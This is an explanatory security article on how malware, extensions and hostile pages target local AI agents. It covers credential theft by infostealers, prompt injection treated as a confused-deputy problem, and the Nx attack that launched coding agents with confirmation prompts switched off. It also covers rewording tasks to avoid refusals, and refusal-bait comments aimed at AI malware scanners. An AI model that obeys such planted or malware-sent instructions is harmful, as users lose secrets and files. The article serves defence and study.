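# Local AI agents as targets for malware, browser extensions and other agents on the same machine

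## What does a local agent hold that other programs on the machine would want?

A local agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop, on a person's computer or in their browser, and acts with that person's access. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) traces the loop for a request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The agent's software assembles a prompt from the request, the agent's stored memory and a list of available tools. The model replies with a call to one of the tools. The software runs the call, adds the result to the conversation and repeats the cycle until the task is complete. The model often runs on a company's servers, but the agent counts as local because its tools act on the user's machine.

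Three kinds of local agent are common. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, edit a programmer's files and run commands in a shell, the text interface from which a user can start any program. Browser agents, such as Claude in Chrome, read pages and click buttons in a browser where the user is already logged in. General assistants, such as the open-source OpenClaw, which appeared in November 2025, do some of both and also handle email, calendars and chat apps.

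This access makes the agent a target for other software on the same machine. A malicious program can copy the agent's stored logins or get the agent to use them.

In this example, Ana builds websites for clients on a laptop with a single user account. She works in a code editor with a coding agent beside it. The editor and the agent exchange messages over a WebSocket, a two-way connection that a web page or program can hold open to a server. Here the server runs on the laptop itself, at the loopback address (127.0.0.1 or ::1, also called localhost), which programs on the same machine use to reach each other. Ana's browser is logged in to her email, her bank and a client's hosting account, and one of its extensions is a second agent, which answers mail and fills in forms. Last week she installed a free file converter that works but is also an infostealer, malware that copies passwords, session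 cookies, tokens and chosen files and sends them to its operator.

### What the two agents hold

A coding agent needs a login to the company that runs its model, usually an API key or a token from a browser sign-in. Both are bearer tokens, which give access to whoever presents them. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code stores its login on macOS in the Keychain, the system's encrypted password store. On Linux, it uses a file in the user's home folder that only the user's account can read or write. On Windows, it uses a file in the user's profile folder, which has the same restriction by default.

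Logins to other services are often stored next to the agent's own login. Agents commonly connect to outside tools and data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and each connection may need its own token. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* describes one Linux credentials file that also held plaintext access tokens for several remote MCP services, including Cloudflare. A general assistant stores more of these logins. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, a page of the project's documentation, lists WhatsApp credentials, tokens for Telegram, Discord and Slack, model logins and MCP tokens, and advises users to assume that anything in OpenClaw's folder may contain secrets. Netwrix, a security company, examined 14 popular AI tools on Windows, macOS and Linux and found most of the credentials in plaintext files at predictable places in the home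 folder. Netwrix sells security products, but the developers' own documentation lists many of the same file paths.

The browser agent does not need a password file, because it works in pages where Ana is already logged in. A website recognises her browser by a session cookie, a small piece of data that it sets when she logs in. A copy of that cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor, as Notebookcheck points out in an article on ChatGPT's cloud browser. A local browser agent is valuable and exposed because it uses the user's existing sessions, whereas ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer with its own cookies and logins.

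A local agent also keeps a record of its past work. Claude Code writes an unencrypted transcript of each session to disk, and Anthropic warns that the transcript includes whatever passes through a tool. If the agent opens a file of passwords or a command prints a key, the transcript will contain that secret too. A user who guarded the original password file well may forget about this second copy. Claude Code deletes most transcripts after 30 days by default. OpenClaw strips recognisable secrets from its logs and transcripts, but the project still warns that transcripts can include pasted secrets, file contents and private messages.

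The agent rereads its memory, unlike its history. Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw and three similar agents and found that they keep memory in text files, with long-term lessons separate from daily notes. A thief who copies these files gets a summary of the user's affairs, and anyone who can write to them can influence later sessions, because the agent's software puts stored memory into the prompt.

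The agent also holds standing approvals. When Ana answers a Claude Code prompt about a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves a rule in a settings file. According to Anthropic, the rule then applies to future sessions anywhere in that project. Claude Code also has a mode that skips the prompts, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments such as virtual machines. Anthropic says the browser agent's side panel defaults to "Automatically approve", although Claude still asks before it opens a financial site. OpenClaw keeps lists of the chat accounts whose messages it accepts.

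Underlying all of these is the agent's ability to read files and run commands. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* that such agents run with the full privileges of the user who launches them. A thief can steal a token or a transcript and use it on another computer. An approval is useful only to someone who can send instructions to the agent on Ana's laptop, so theft is only part of the subject.

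### Why the converter can read the agents' files

Windows, macOS and Linux give each process, or running program, its own memory and label it with the user account that started it. When a process tries to open a file, the operating system compares that label with the file's permissions and ordinarily checks nothing else about the program. This design comes from shared computers, where the threat to one person's files was another person. Ana is the only user of her laptop. File permissions would stop a second person with an account there, but the converter is a same-user process, meaning it runs under the same account as the agent, so it can open the file that only her account may read. Anthropic describes these permissions as the only protection for Claude Code's transcripts. OpenClaw tells users to treat disk access as the trust boundary and to run agents under separate accounts or on separate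 machines for stronger isolation.

Some desktop programs, however, run in a sandbox that limits what they can open. macOS prompts the user before a program first opens certain folders, and its Keychain can tie an entry to particular programs, though how well it protects Claude Code's login is disputed. According to Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* (2026), the security firm Silverfort found that any local process could silently read the login stored there, while Anthropic maintains that the behaviour is not a vulnerability and closed Silverfort's report as out of scope.

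Phones separate apps from each other more strictly than desktops do. Android uses the same Linux accounts, but the system assigns a separate user ID to every app, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then treats two apps much as a desktop treats two people, so app A cannot read app B's data. On an iPhone, all third-party apps run as one user, called "mobile". Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* describes how the system still confines each app to its own home directory and grants anything further through entitlements, which are signed statements of what the app may do. Programs can therefore share an account without sharing files, but desktop systems mostly let them share both, and a great deal of desktop software, including coding agents, depends on being able to open whatever the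 user can open.

Browsers also keep their contents apart. A sandbox keeps web pages away from the laptop's files, and the same-origin policy stops a page from reading pages from other origins. An origin is the scheme, host and port in a page's address. A shopping site in one tab therefore cannot read the bank's site in the next. Extensions have their own storage and a list of permissions. But an extension with permission for a site can run a content script, which is code placed inside the site's pages, and read what Ana reads there.

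A browser agent is designed to work across the boundaries that browsers enforce between sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with agents in January and February 2026. All seven agents could work on pages as the logged-in user sees them. Four of them (ChatGPT Atlas in its Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet) could also read content embedded from a different origin, which the browser would not let the page itself read. The researchers showed that such content could be stolen through the agent in Atlas. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. The experiments covered the versions available that winter, so they are better evidence about the design than about any current release. Once an agent can read across origins, keeping one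 site's data from another depends on the agent resisting instructions planted in a page.

### The confused deputy

A program can do damage with its access without being malicious. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler had permission to write to files in SYSX so that it could record statistics about its own use there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was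 lost.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to put debugging output in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but then someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare did add a system call that let the compiler declare whether it was acting on its own authority or its user's, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy attributed the problem to the fact that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority separate.

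Hardy favoured capabilities as the remedy. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. Users hand over a capability instead of a file name, so they cannot hand over a right they do not have. "Confused deputy", from Hardy's title, has since become the general term for a program that is induced to use its authority for a caller who lacks that authority.

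Ana's browser agent can be in the same position as the compiler. She asks it to draft replies to her email, and one message contains hidden instructions to do something else with the mailbox. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* uses much the same example to explain prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an unauthorised source as if it were an instruction from its user. The sender has no access to Ana's mailbox, but the agent may use its own access on the sender's behalf.

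The agent is harder to protect than Tymshare's compiler in one respect. The compiler received its two file names by separate routes, one written into its code and the other typed by the user, so a better system could have kept track of which was which. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a language model has no such separation to preserve, because its prompt is one run of text from which it predicts what comes next. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that designers can make prompt injection rarer and less harmful but should not expect to eliminate it.

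An agent can also fail outside the model. Suppose the coding agent's server on the loopback address accepts orders from any program that connects. The converter can then send an order that looks like an ordinary request from the editor, and the model will carry it out. The fault is in the surrounding software, which failed to check the caller, rather than in how the model handles misleading text, so an engineer can repair it with an ordinary software fix.

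### Five attackers and four kinds of attack

A counterpart is any program, page, extension or agent that sends a local agent messages or receives them from it. Most counterparts are harmless, like Ana's editor. The hostile ones differ mainly in how much they can reach without involving an agent.

| Attacker | On Ana's laptop | What it can reach by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | A page open in one of her tabs | Data of its own origin; network requests to other addresses, within the browser's limits |
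| Browser extension | A coupon finder | The sites and browser functions that its permissions cover |
| Another agent | The coding agent, after it has read a file with planted instructions | The tools and approvals of that agent |
| Same-user process | The file converter | Nearly all of Ana's files; the ability to start and stop her programs |
| Administrator-level process | The converter, if Ana types an administrator password for it | Every account's files and, in most cases, the memory of other programs |

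The order is rough. A coupon finder with permission for every website can read more of Ana's banking information than a coding agent confined to one folder can. The other agent usually runs as a same-user process too, but it ranks below the converter because the converter runs its author's code directly, while an attacker controls the agent only through text. The agent's model may ignore the planted instructions, or its software may stop and wait for Ana's approval.

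The converter can steal credentials by copying the coding agent's login file and the browser's cookies, which its operator can then use from another computer. A web page cannot open those files, so it would have to get an agent to disclose their contents.

Sending the agent orders requires no access to the secrets, so it is the natural method for web pages and browser extensions. These orders can also use the standing approvals. If Ana has told the coding agent to stop asking about a certain command, an order that uses that command will run without a prompt, whoever sent it.

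An attacker can also change the agent's settings and wait. Anthropic documents that Claude Code reads its settings from ordinary files, including one in the user's home folder. A program that can write to such a file can add an approval that Ana never gave. OpenClaw guards against one form of this by preventing a settings file inside a downloaded project from replacing the user's model credentials or redirecting the agent's connections to another server. But the same values still take effect in the user's own configuration, which the converter can edit as easily as Ana can.

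The last method is impersonation. A program may pose as the agent to Ana or to an online service, or as the editor to the agent. A stolen bearer token is most of what a program needs to impersonate the agent online, because the service receives the same token either way. On the laptop, the operating system can supply peer credentials, which are facts it guarantees about the process at the other end of a local connection. The most familiar of these is the user account, but the editor, the coding agent and the converter all run under Ana's account, so it does not distinguish them.

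## How do infostealers take an agent's credentials, and what can thieves do with them?

The file converter on Ana's laptop runs under her account, so it can copy most of her agents' files without bypassing any protection. Infostealers took browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets this way for years before local agents existed. In 2026, security companies began to find agents' files among the stolen data, and then found malware that its operators had configured to look for those files.

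### From a download to someone else's login

The victim usually installs the malware by mistake, as Ana did. Games are a common disguise. Okta, which sells login and identity services, found one infected machine whose owner had downloaded a doctored copy of the strategy game *Hearts of Iron IV* containing a stealer named Remus. Other attackers pose as suppliers of the agents. In *Fake Claude Code, Real Malware*, Vincent and Rousseau (2026) tracked a campaign that used 88 web domains to imitate Claude Code and other AI developer tools. According to TechRadar's *Infostealers are being disguised as Claude Code*, the security company Kaspersky also found fake Claude Code download sites, which installed the stealer Amatera on Windows and Atomic Stealer (AMOS) on macOS.

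Infostealers work from a list of files to take. Many download this list from their operator, according to Rubín's *Infostealers Have Found a New Target*, a September 2026 analysis for the security company Gen Digital. The list can specify folders, file names, extensions and databases, as well as how deep to search and how large a file to accept. An operator who learns where a new agent keeps its login can add that location, and copies of the malware already on victims' machines will start collecting from it. Ana's converter might have ignored her coding agent's files at first and begun copying them a week later. Some stealers can't download a list, and some data needs decryption code written for a particular product. But to take a plaintext file from a predictable folder, an operator whose malware does download its list only has to add a line to it.

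The malware sends the files to its operator together with the browser's saved passwords and cookies. Criminals call the bundle from one machine a log, and they sell logs on forums and messaging channels. Okta found that sellers give some logs away to attract subscribers. It also found that buyers have software for searching logs, including one tool with a panel for picking out the session tokens of AI services. So the person who uses Ana's login may have had nothing to do with the converter. The Hacker News' *New VOLTA Infostealer Uses Claude, Gemini, and Kimi AI to Rank Victims* (2026) describes a Windows stealer that uses language models to estimate how much money each victim's data could bring and sends the results over Telegram.

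The last step is replay, in which the thief sends a copy of Ana's token from another computer. This gives the thief the same access as Ana, because the service checks her password and second factor only when she logs in. To replay browser sessions, thieves use "anti-detect" browsers, which can load stolen session data and route traffic through a proxy so that the account does not appear to jump between distant countries. An API key is easier to replay because any program can send it with a request.

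Stronger login methods do not stop a thief from replaying a stolen token, because the service issues the token after login. Boyton and Sancho report in *From Stealers to Systems* that passkeys and other phishing-resistant methods are reducing the resale value of passwords. A replay can still fail if the token has expired, the service has cancelled it, or the victim's employer accepts connections only from approved network addresses.

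### What the thieves gain

The simplest benefit to a thief is free use of an expensive model, which security researchers call LLMjacking. According to Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026), a thief who gets into a Claude account first uses up the plan's allowance and can then spend any extra credits the owner has bought. If the owner has turned on automatic top-ups, that spending triggers further purchases.

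A stolen API key with no spending cap can cost far more. Okta mentions recent losses of nearly $1 million, $600,000 and $25,000. It attributes the $600,000 loss to a stolen API key but traces none of the three to an infostealer. *Token Jacking* also reports that Unit 42's incident responders have handled a growing number of cases with large losses. Thieves can also sell the capacity instead of using it. Gizmodo describes Telegram sellers who offer Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Cursor logins with bulk discounts, money-back guarantees and round-the-clock support.

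Other files in the agent's folder can be worth more to a thief than access to the model. An MCP configuration may contain logins for code repositories, databases and cloud services. Rubín cautions that stealing the configuration does not automatically give a thief access to every connected service, because some connections use short-lived credentials or protected storage, or ask the user to approve the login. If the file contains a reusable secret, though, the thief can use it to access the service without going through the agent.

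An agent's history and memory help a thief work out what stolen credentials can be used for. Suppose the converter copies a hosting token from Ana's coding agent. The token is just a string of characters, but the agent's transcripts could identify the client, the server and the database behind the site. Rubín argues that transcripts can save an attacker days of reconnaissance, because developers discuss a system's structure, known problems and security tools with their agents. Account details such as the subscription type and billing status also help criminals choose valuable victims. Ana can cancel the token, but the thief would still have the information in the transcripts.

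The misuse that companies documented in 2026 was mainly theft of paid capacity. There is much less public evidence of thieves using an agent's history to break into something else, so the argument that they could do so is based mostly on what the files contain.

### From bulk collection to theft aimed at agents

In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealer infections, reported that malware had copied a victim's OpenClaw files. The main configuration file contained a gateway token, which a program presents when it connects to OpenClaw's server on the user's machine. According to Hudson Rock, a thief could use the token to connect from another machine if the server's port was exposed to the network. Another file contained the private key that the victim's device uses to sign messages to OpenClaw, so a thief might be able to pose as that device. The malware also took the agent's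 memory and a file called soul.md, which describes how the agent should behave.

Hudson Rock's evidence shows that a real infostealer collected an agent's token, keys and memory files together, though the evidence comes from a single machine. The company judged that the memory files probably held daily logs, private messages and calendar entries. It did not report that anyone had used the stolen files.

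The malware collected OpenClaw's files with a general routine that searched for certain file extensions and folder names, not with a module built for OpenClaw. Hudson Rock's Alon Gal told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf stealer active since 2018. Hudson Rock gives ".openclaw" as an example of the folder names, but it is unclear whether the operator had listed that folder or a broader search had picked it up. The company expected dedicated modules to follow.

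By May, Vincent and Rousseau had described a stealer built to take API keys from Cline and Continue, two AI coding assistants. They called it the first of its kind, which is hard to check because operators can change their target lists at any time, but the malware clearly searched for these tools by name.

At the end of August, Anthropic warned some Claude users that someone had stolen their login sessions. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts* reproduces much of the email, as shared by a user who had downloaded a pirated game. Anthropic listed the malware involved as Vidar, Lumma, StealC, RedLine and Acreed on Windows, and AMOS on a small number of Macs. All of these were general-purpose malware, and they probably took the Claude sessions along with many other things. A thief later began to pick the Claude sessions out of the collected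 data and use them.

Anthropic's warning is the best evidence of actual misuse, because the company could see activity on the accounts. The company told users that their usage limits might have seemed to refill and then drain while they were not using Claude. It signed out the affected sessions, so the stolen copies no longer worked, and removed saved payment cards.

Signing out does not remove the malware, which can copy the next session as soon as the user logs in again. Malwarebytes therefore advises users to clean the computer before they log back in or change any passwords. Users may also need to cancel access in several places. One button logs a user out of Claude in browsers, phone apps and desktop apps, but Anthropic lists Claude Code's tokens on a separate settings page. Users also need to cancel API keys and the tokens for MCP connections at the services that issued them.

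For Rubín's September analysis, researchers examined the collection rules of several stealers and found that they listed folders belonging to particular agents. This is good evidence of deliberate targeting, since somebody had to write those folders into the rules. The researchers saw more than 5,000 samples of one stealer, CallbackBeaver, in 30 days, and Rubín writes that agent data was appearing in another stealer's rules almost every day. Over three months, Gen's security software also detected Amatera or Remus on the machines of tens of thousands of customers, though Rubín notes that these detections do not amount to successful infections.

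Two more reports followed in October. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) describes research by the security company Symantec on Aoki, a stealer that first appeared earlier that year. Early versions took data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers, and newer ones also target many AI tools. Eight days later, *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* (Boero, 2026) reported that Check Point Research had identified a stealer called Aokigahara, which also seeks cloud logins and developers' secrets.

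Aoki and Aokigahara may be the same malware, since their names and targets are similar, but this is unconfirmed. Symantec said it knew of no link between Aoki and any existing family, but that was before Boero's article appeared. The overlap in targets is weak evidence, because many stealers now look for the same few products. Shared code or servers would be much stronger evidence.

| Stealer | AI tools whose data it seeks | Described by |
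|---|---|---|
| Amatera | Cline, Continue | Rubín |
| Remus | Claude, Cursor, OpenCode | Rubín |
| CallbackBeaver | Claude, Cursor | Rubín |
| Djinn Stealer (macOS) | Claude, Codex, Gemini, Cline, OpenCode, Kilo | Rubín |
| Aoki | Claude, ChatGPT, Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini, JetBrains AI Assistant, Kiro | Coker |
| Aokigahara | Claude, ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot | Boero |

### How much of the stolen data belongs to agents?

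AI credentials are still a small share of what infostealers take. In September 2026 the cloud security company Wiz published an analysis of secrets that NordStellar, a threat intelligence service, had detected on infected machines. According to IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026), about 5% of the secrets were for AI platforms, mostly OpenAI API keys, compared with 46% for Amazon Web Services (AWS) and 13% for Google Cloud. Three stealers, Lumma, RedLine and Vidar, were behind 85.7% of the incidents.

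These are percentages of secrets, and a single victim can lose many, so the 5% figure does not mean that one victim in twenty lost an AI login. The percentages also depend on which kinds of secret the detection software recognises and which infections NordStellar can see. The malware ranking varies with the sample too. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, which counts 7.4 million infected machines in the first half of 2026, puts Vidar, StealC and Lumma at the top. Flashpoint classifies Remus as a clone of Lumma, so at least one branch of a leading family already targets Claude, Cursor and OpenCode.

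Okta analysed logs that a seller had released for free on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The logs came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries, and 404 of those computers, or about 7%, had Anthropic login tokens on them. Of the 561 Anthropic tokens, 164 had not yet expired on the day of the release. Okta also found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them from OpenAI. A thief can replay an encrypted token without decrypting it, because the service decrypts it on arrival. The logs contained only 24 API keys that still worked, across four AI services.

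Okta's conclusion that most of the infected machines held AI-related session tokens depends heavily on Google, whose tokens were on 4,144 machines. Google uses one login for all its services, so the count may include people who have never used its AI products. The free logs were advertising for a paid service and may differ from what paying customers receive. Neither Okta's figures nor Wiz's separate local agents from ordinary chatbots, so a stolen ChatGPT cookie counts the same whether or not its owner had an agent installed.

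### Storing logins where other programs cannot read them

An agent can keep its login in the operating system's credential store instead of an ordinary file. The store encrypts the login and releases it on request, so a stealer that only copies files can't get a usable login from it. Developers often have this choice already. IntelFusions notes that GitHub's command-line program saves its token in plaintext only when no system store is available, while GitLab's uses plaintext unless the user adds an option.

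If the store releases the secret to any program running under Ana's account, the converter can request it just as the agent does. Rubín similarly notes that encrypting files adds little if the key is stored beside the data or if the application unlocks everything for any process running as the user. The macOS Keychain can restrict which programs get a secret, but Microsoft has observed campaigns in which Mac stealers, including DigitStealer, MacSync and AMOS, take secrets from keychains. Malware can, for example, show a fake prompt and unlock the keychain with the password the user types.

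Google tried to close this gap for Chrome on Windows in 2024 with App-Bound Encryption. A system service with more privileges than Ana's own programs helps decrypt the browser's data, but first checks that the request comes from Chrome. The converter fails that check even though it runs under the same account as the browser.

Okta reports that malware developers quickly found workarounds for App-Bound Encryption. Malware with administrator rights can interfere with the service, and malware that gets its own code running inside Chrome will pass the check as Chrome. The encryption makes theft harder, but the unexpired browser tokens in Okta's logs suggest that infostealers still steal many of them. It also protects only the browser's data, so the developer of a coding agent that keeps its login in a plaintext file would have to build something similar.

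### Making a stolen login less useful

Services can also limit what a thief gains from a copied token. OAuth, a common standard for granting programs access to accounts, lets a service issue two tokens. The program sends the access token with each request, and this token may expire within an hour. The program stores the refresh token and uses it to get new access tokens. The service can also restrict both tokens to certain actions, so Ana could let her agent update one client's website without giving it access to the whole hosting account.

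A short-lived access token offers little protection if the thief also gets the refresh token, and agents often store the two together. According to IntelFusions, the tokens in AWS's sign-in cache typically last up to 90 days, while Google Cloud's refresh tokens generally work until an administrator revokes them. Revocation can be slow to take effect. According to the security company Red Canary, after an administrator revokes an AWS sign-in session, access tokens already issued keep working for an hour by default, and credentials that an attacker has obtained with them can last up to 12 hours. For API keys, Okta recommends spending caps and lists of approved network addresses, which limit the damage even if nobody notices the theft.

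A more thorough remedy is to stop using bearer tokens, so that a copy of the token is no longer enough. Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), an extension to OAuth, does this with a pair of cryptographic keys:

1. The agent creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key.
2. When the agent logs in, the login server issues a token linked to the public key.
3. With every request, the agent sends the token and a short statement signed with the private key. The statement includes the web address, the type of request, the time and a fingerprint of the token.
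4. The service accepts the request only if the signature matches the public key linked to the token.

A thief who has only the token cannot produce the signature. Copying an old signed statement does not help much either, because it is valid only for one address and a short time.

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) apply the same idea to browser cookies. At login, the browser creates a key pair and, where possible, keeps the private key in a security chip from which it cannot be exported. The website then issues a cookie that expires quickly. To renew it, the browser must use the private key to sign a new challenge from the website. If the converter copies the cookie, its operator can use it on another computer only until the next renewal.

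Both methods depend on where the private key is stored. DPoP does not require a security chip, so a developer could follow the standard and still leave the key in an ordinary file. Malware could then steal the key along with the token, as it did with the device's private key and gateway token in the OpenClaw theft. A thief with both can sign requests from anywhere.

Adoption of Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) is still early. Okta notes that Chrome 145 for Windows, released in March 2026, can support DBSC, but each website has to add support on its own servers. Claude's login sessions evidently were not effectively bound to a device in August 2026, since thieves could use stolen copies. It is unclear whether any widely used local agent now ties its own login to a key in hardware. Agents do use more modest protections, such as Claude Code's Keychain entry on macOS and restricted file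 permissions that do not stop other processes running as the same user.

Even a key that never leaves the chip does not protect Ana while the converter is running on her laptop. The converter can't copy the key, but it may be able to request a signature as her other programs do. It could also take control of the browser and send the request through it, and the browser would add a valid signature as usual. The hosting company would see the right token, key and computer.

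The attack would be less convenient for criminals, who could no longer sell the login in a log for a stranger to use months later. They would need malware that stayed active on the laptop while they worked. Some malware already runs the victim's own agent on the laptop to search for secrets.

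## Can malware put an installed agent to work for itself?

Malware has already used installed agents in two ways. In August 2025, malicious code on developers' computers started the coding agents it found there, gave them a task and switched off their confirmation prompts. In 2026, self-copying malware edited agents' settings so that the attacker's program would run whenever the user opened a session. Neither method requires a copy of the agent's login, so tying the login to one computer does not prevent either one.

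### Starting the agent with an attacker's task

People usually start a coding agent in a terminal and type their requests, but a script can also start the agent, give it a task and collect the answer. Developers use scripts for jobs such as overnight tests, when nobody is there to approve each step, so many agents have an option that approves every tool call in advance. Claude Code's option has the word "dangerously" in its name, which may make a person hesitate, but a program can still use it.

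The file converter on Ana's laptop could launch her coding agent this way, supplying its own task and turning off confirmation. The agent would load its login as usual, and the company that runs the model would receive an ordinary request from Ana's laptop and charge it to her plan. The agent's software would treat the task as Ana's because it started under her account.

The converter can already read nearly all of Ana's files, but an attacker might still use her agent because it can work from a description of what to look for, while ordinary malware needs file names and folders. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* suggests that this flexibility, and the novelty of the method, may also help malware avoid detection. However, using the agent gives the attack more ways to fail, since the agent may not be installed or logged in, or may refuse the request. Wiz measured how often the attack failed.

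### The Nx attack

Nx is a tool for managing large JavaScript projects. Developers install it from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. In August 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw in one of the project's automated workflows, stole a token for publishing on npm and released malicious versions of several Nx packages. The attack is known as "s1ngularity", after the repositories that the malware created.

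The malware's ordinary code copied tokens for npm and for GitHub, where many developers store their code. It also copied environment variables, settings that often include passwords and keys. It then created a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and uploaded everything there, where anyone could download it. This exposed secrets from more than 1,700 users.

The malware also looked for three command-line agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with confirmation switched off and told it to search the disk and save a list of files that might be valuable. Ordinary code, not the agent, then uploaded the listed files.

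Wiz collected data on more than a thousand of the cases and worked out where the search had failed.

| What the attack needed | What Wiz found |
|---|---|
| An agent on the machine | About 50% of victims had at least one. Most of those had Claude; about 15% of all victims had Gemini and 5% had Amazon Q |
| An agent that could run | Some had no credit left, a faulty login or broken MCP settings, or still required an approval |
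| A model that accepted the task | Claude refused in almost a quarter of interactions, and Gemini refused less often |
| A search of the right folders | Gemini's default folder limits stopped almost a quarter of its runs. Many other searches, across all the tools, covered only Nx's own folder |
| Files to upload | The agent step succeeded in under a quarter of cases |
| Secrets in those files | More than 20,000 files held fewer than 100 unique valid secrets |

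These percentages have different bases, so they cannot be multiplied. Wiz does not say what the "under a quarter" is a fraction of, but it found leaked files in 250 of its thousand or more cases, which suggests that the base is every case, including those with no agent installed. If so, the agent step produced an upload for nearly half of the victims who had an agent. Some of those uploads were worthless, because an agent that searched only Nx's own folder found the same 14 or 15 harmless files each time.

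The agents' searches produced fewer than one valid secret per 200 files. The whole attack exposed more than 2,000 verified secrets, so the agents account for at most about 5% of them. The malware's ordinary code took most of the rest from places where developers' tools routinely store them. The secrets the agents found were mostly for AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency, although the first version of the malware had told the agents to look for wallets.

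The ordinary code also led to the later damage. GitHub took down the repositories of stolen data, but almost 90% of the GitHub tokens in them still worked more than a day later. In a second phase, the attacker used leaked tokens to make public over 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts. Wiz found thousands more valid credentials in those repositories. A third phase began on 31 August, in which two compromised accounts were used to publish over 500 repositories belonging to one organisation.

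The Nx attacker therefore gained little from the agents, partly because a short script can list files with suspicious names and the most useful tokens were in predictable places anyway. The attacker was also rewriting the instructions during the attack, and the August 2025 agents were much less capable than today's. The malware never told an agent to use its connections to other services. An attacker might gain more by having Ana's coding agent look through a client's database that it can already open, but the Nx figures provide no evidence about that kind of attack.

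### How much did the refusals help?

A model that refuses a malicious task stops that run, and Claude's refusals protected some victims' files. But the refusals depended heavily on wording. The malicious packages contained at least three versions of the instructions. One described the agent as an authorised penetration tester, meaning someone hired to break into a system to test its defences. The attacker presumably hoped this would make the search sound legitimate, but Wiz found that the phrase led models to refuse. Another version asked for a plain search for configuration files, which developers request every day.

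The model can check the text of a request but not who sent it. If the converter sends words that Ana might have typed, the text gives the model no good reason to refuse. A stricter model would reject more attacks, but also more of Ana's own requests to find a configuration file.

Refusals are also inconsistent. A refused request may succeed on a second attempt or with another company's model, and malware can easily try again. A refusal could still warn the user that something on the machine is sending suspicious tasks, but in an unattended run the agent's software would have to report the refusal.

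By 2026, attackers were using language models' refusals to try to get malware past security scanners. Some security companies use language models to scan new software packages for malware. Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) describes a package whose malicious code sat next to a long comment asking for help with nuclear and biological weapons. The comment did nothing when the program ran, but it was probably meant to make an AI scanner refuse to read the file and then let the package through. Dataminr, a threat intelligence company, notes that the trick has no effect on conventional scanners. Tenable advises companies to treat a scanner's refusal as suspicious and send the file to a tool that does not use a language model.

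### The Binance theft

A much larger theft also involved a victim's own AI tool, but it is unclear whether malware was sending the tool instructions. In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that they had infected an engineer's computer in September with a coding test from a fake job interview. On 20 October they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions.

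Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* points out that Binance's report does not explain how the attackers used the AI tool. Malware on the infected computer might have started a local agent, as in the Nx attack, or the attackers might have used the engineer's login to open an AI service on the company's network. The published account fits either explanation, so the theft is not a confirmed case of local software commanding an agent.

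Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the tool was the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other steps, including the fake recruiter and the reuse of stolen credentials, and says that "none of it required a model". Segal also calls the theft the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what attackers can do with a victim's AI tools. The Nx attack had raised the same question fourteen months earlier, though that attacker gained very little from the agents.

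### Requiring consent for unattended runs

The direct remedy for the Nx method is to stop a program from switching off an agent's confirmation prompts by itself. The agent's software could ask the user for fresh consent before starting work with every action approved in advance. Claude Code had a similar protection in August 2025. On some machines, the mode that skips permission prompts needed approval, and Wiz lists this among the things that stopped the malware. Gemini CLI's folder limits had a similar effect. Both protections were part of the agent's software, so the attacker could not get past them by rewording the task.

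An approval of this kind is only as strong as the way the software collects and stores it. If the agent asks once and saves the answer in Ana's home folder, the converter may be able to write the answer there itself. If the agent asks in a terminal window, malware that started the agent can also send the keystrokes for "yes". A stronger version would have the operating system ask for a password or fingerprint each time, in a window that other programs cannot operate. Ana could then no longer run overnight jobs on her everyday account and would need a separate account or a virtual machine for them.

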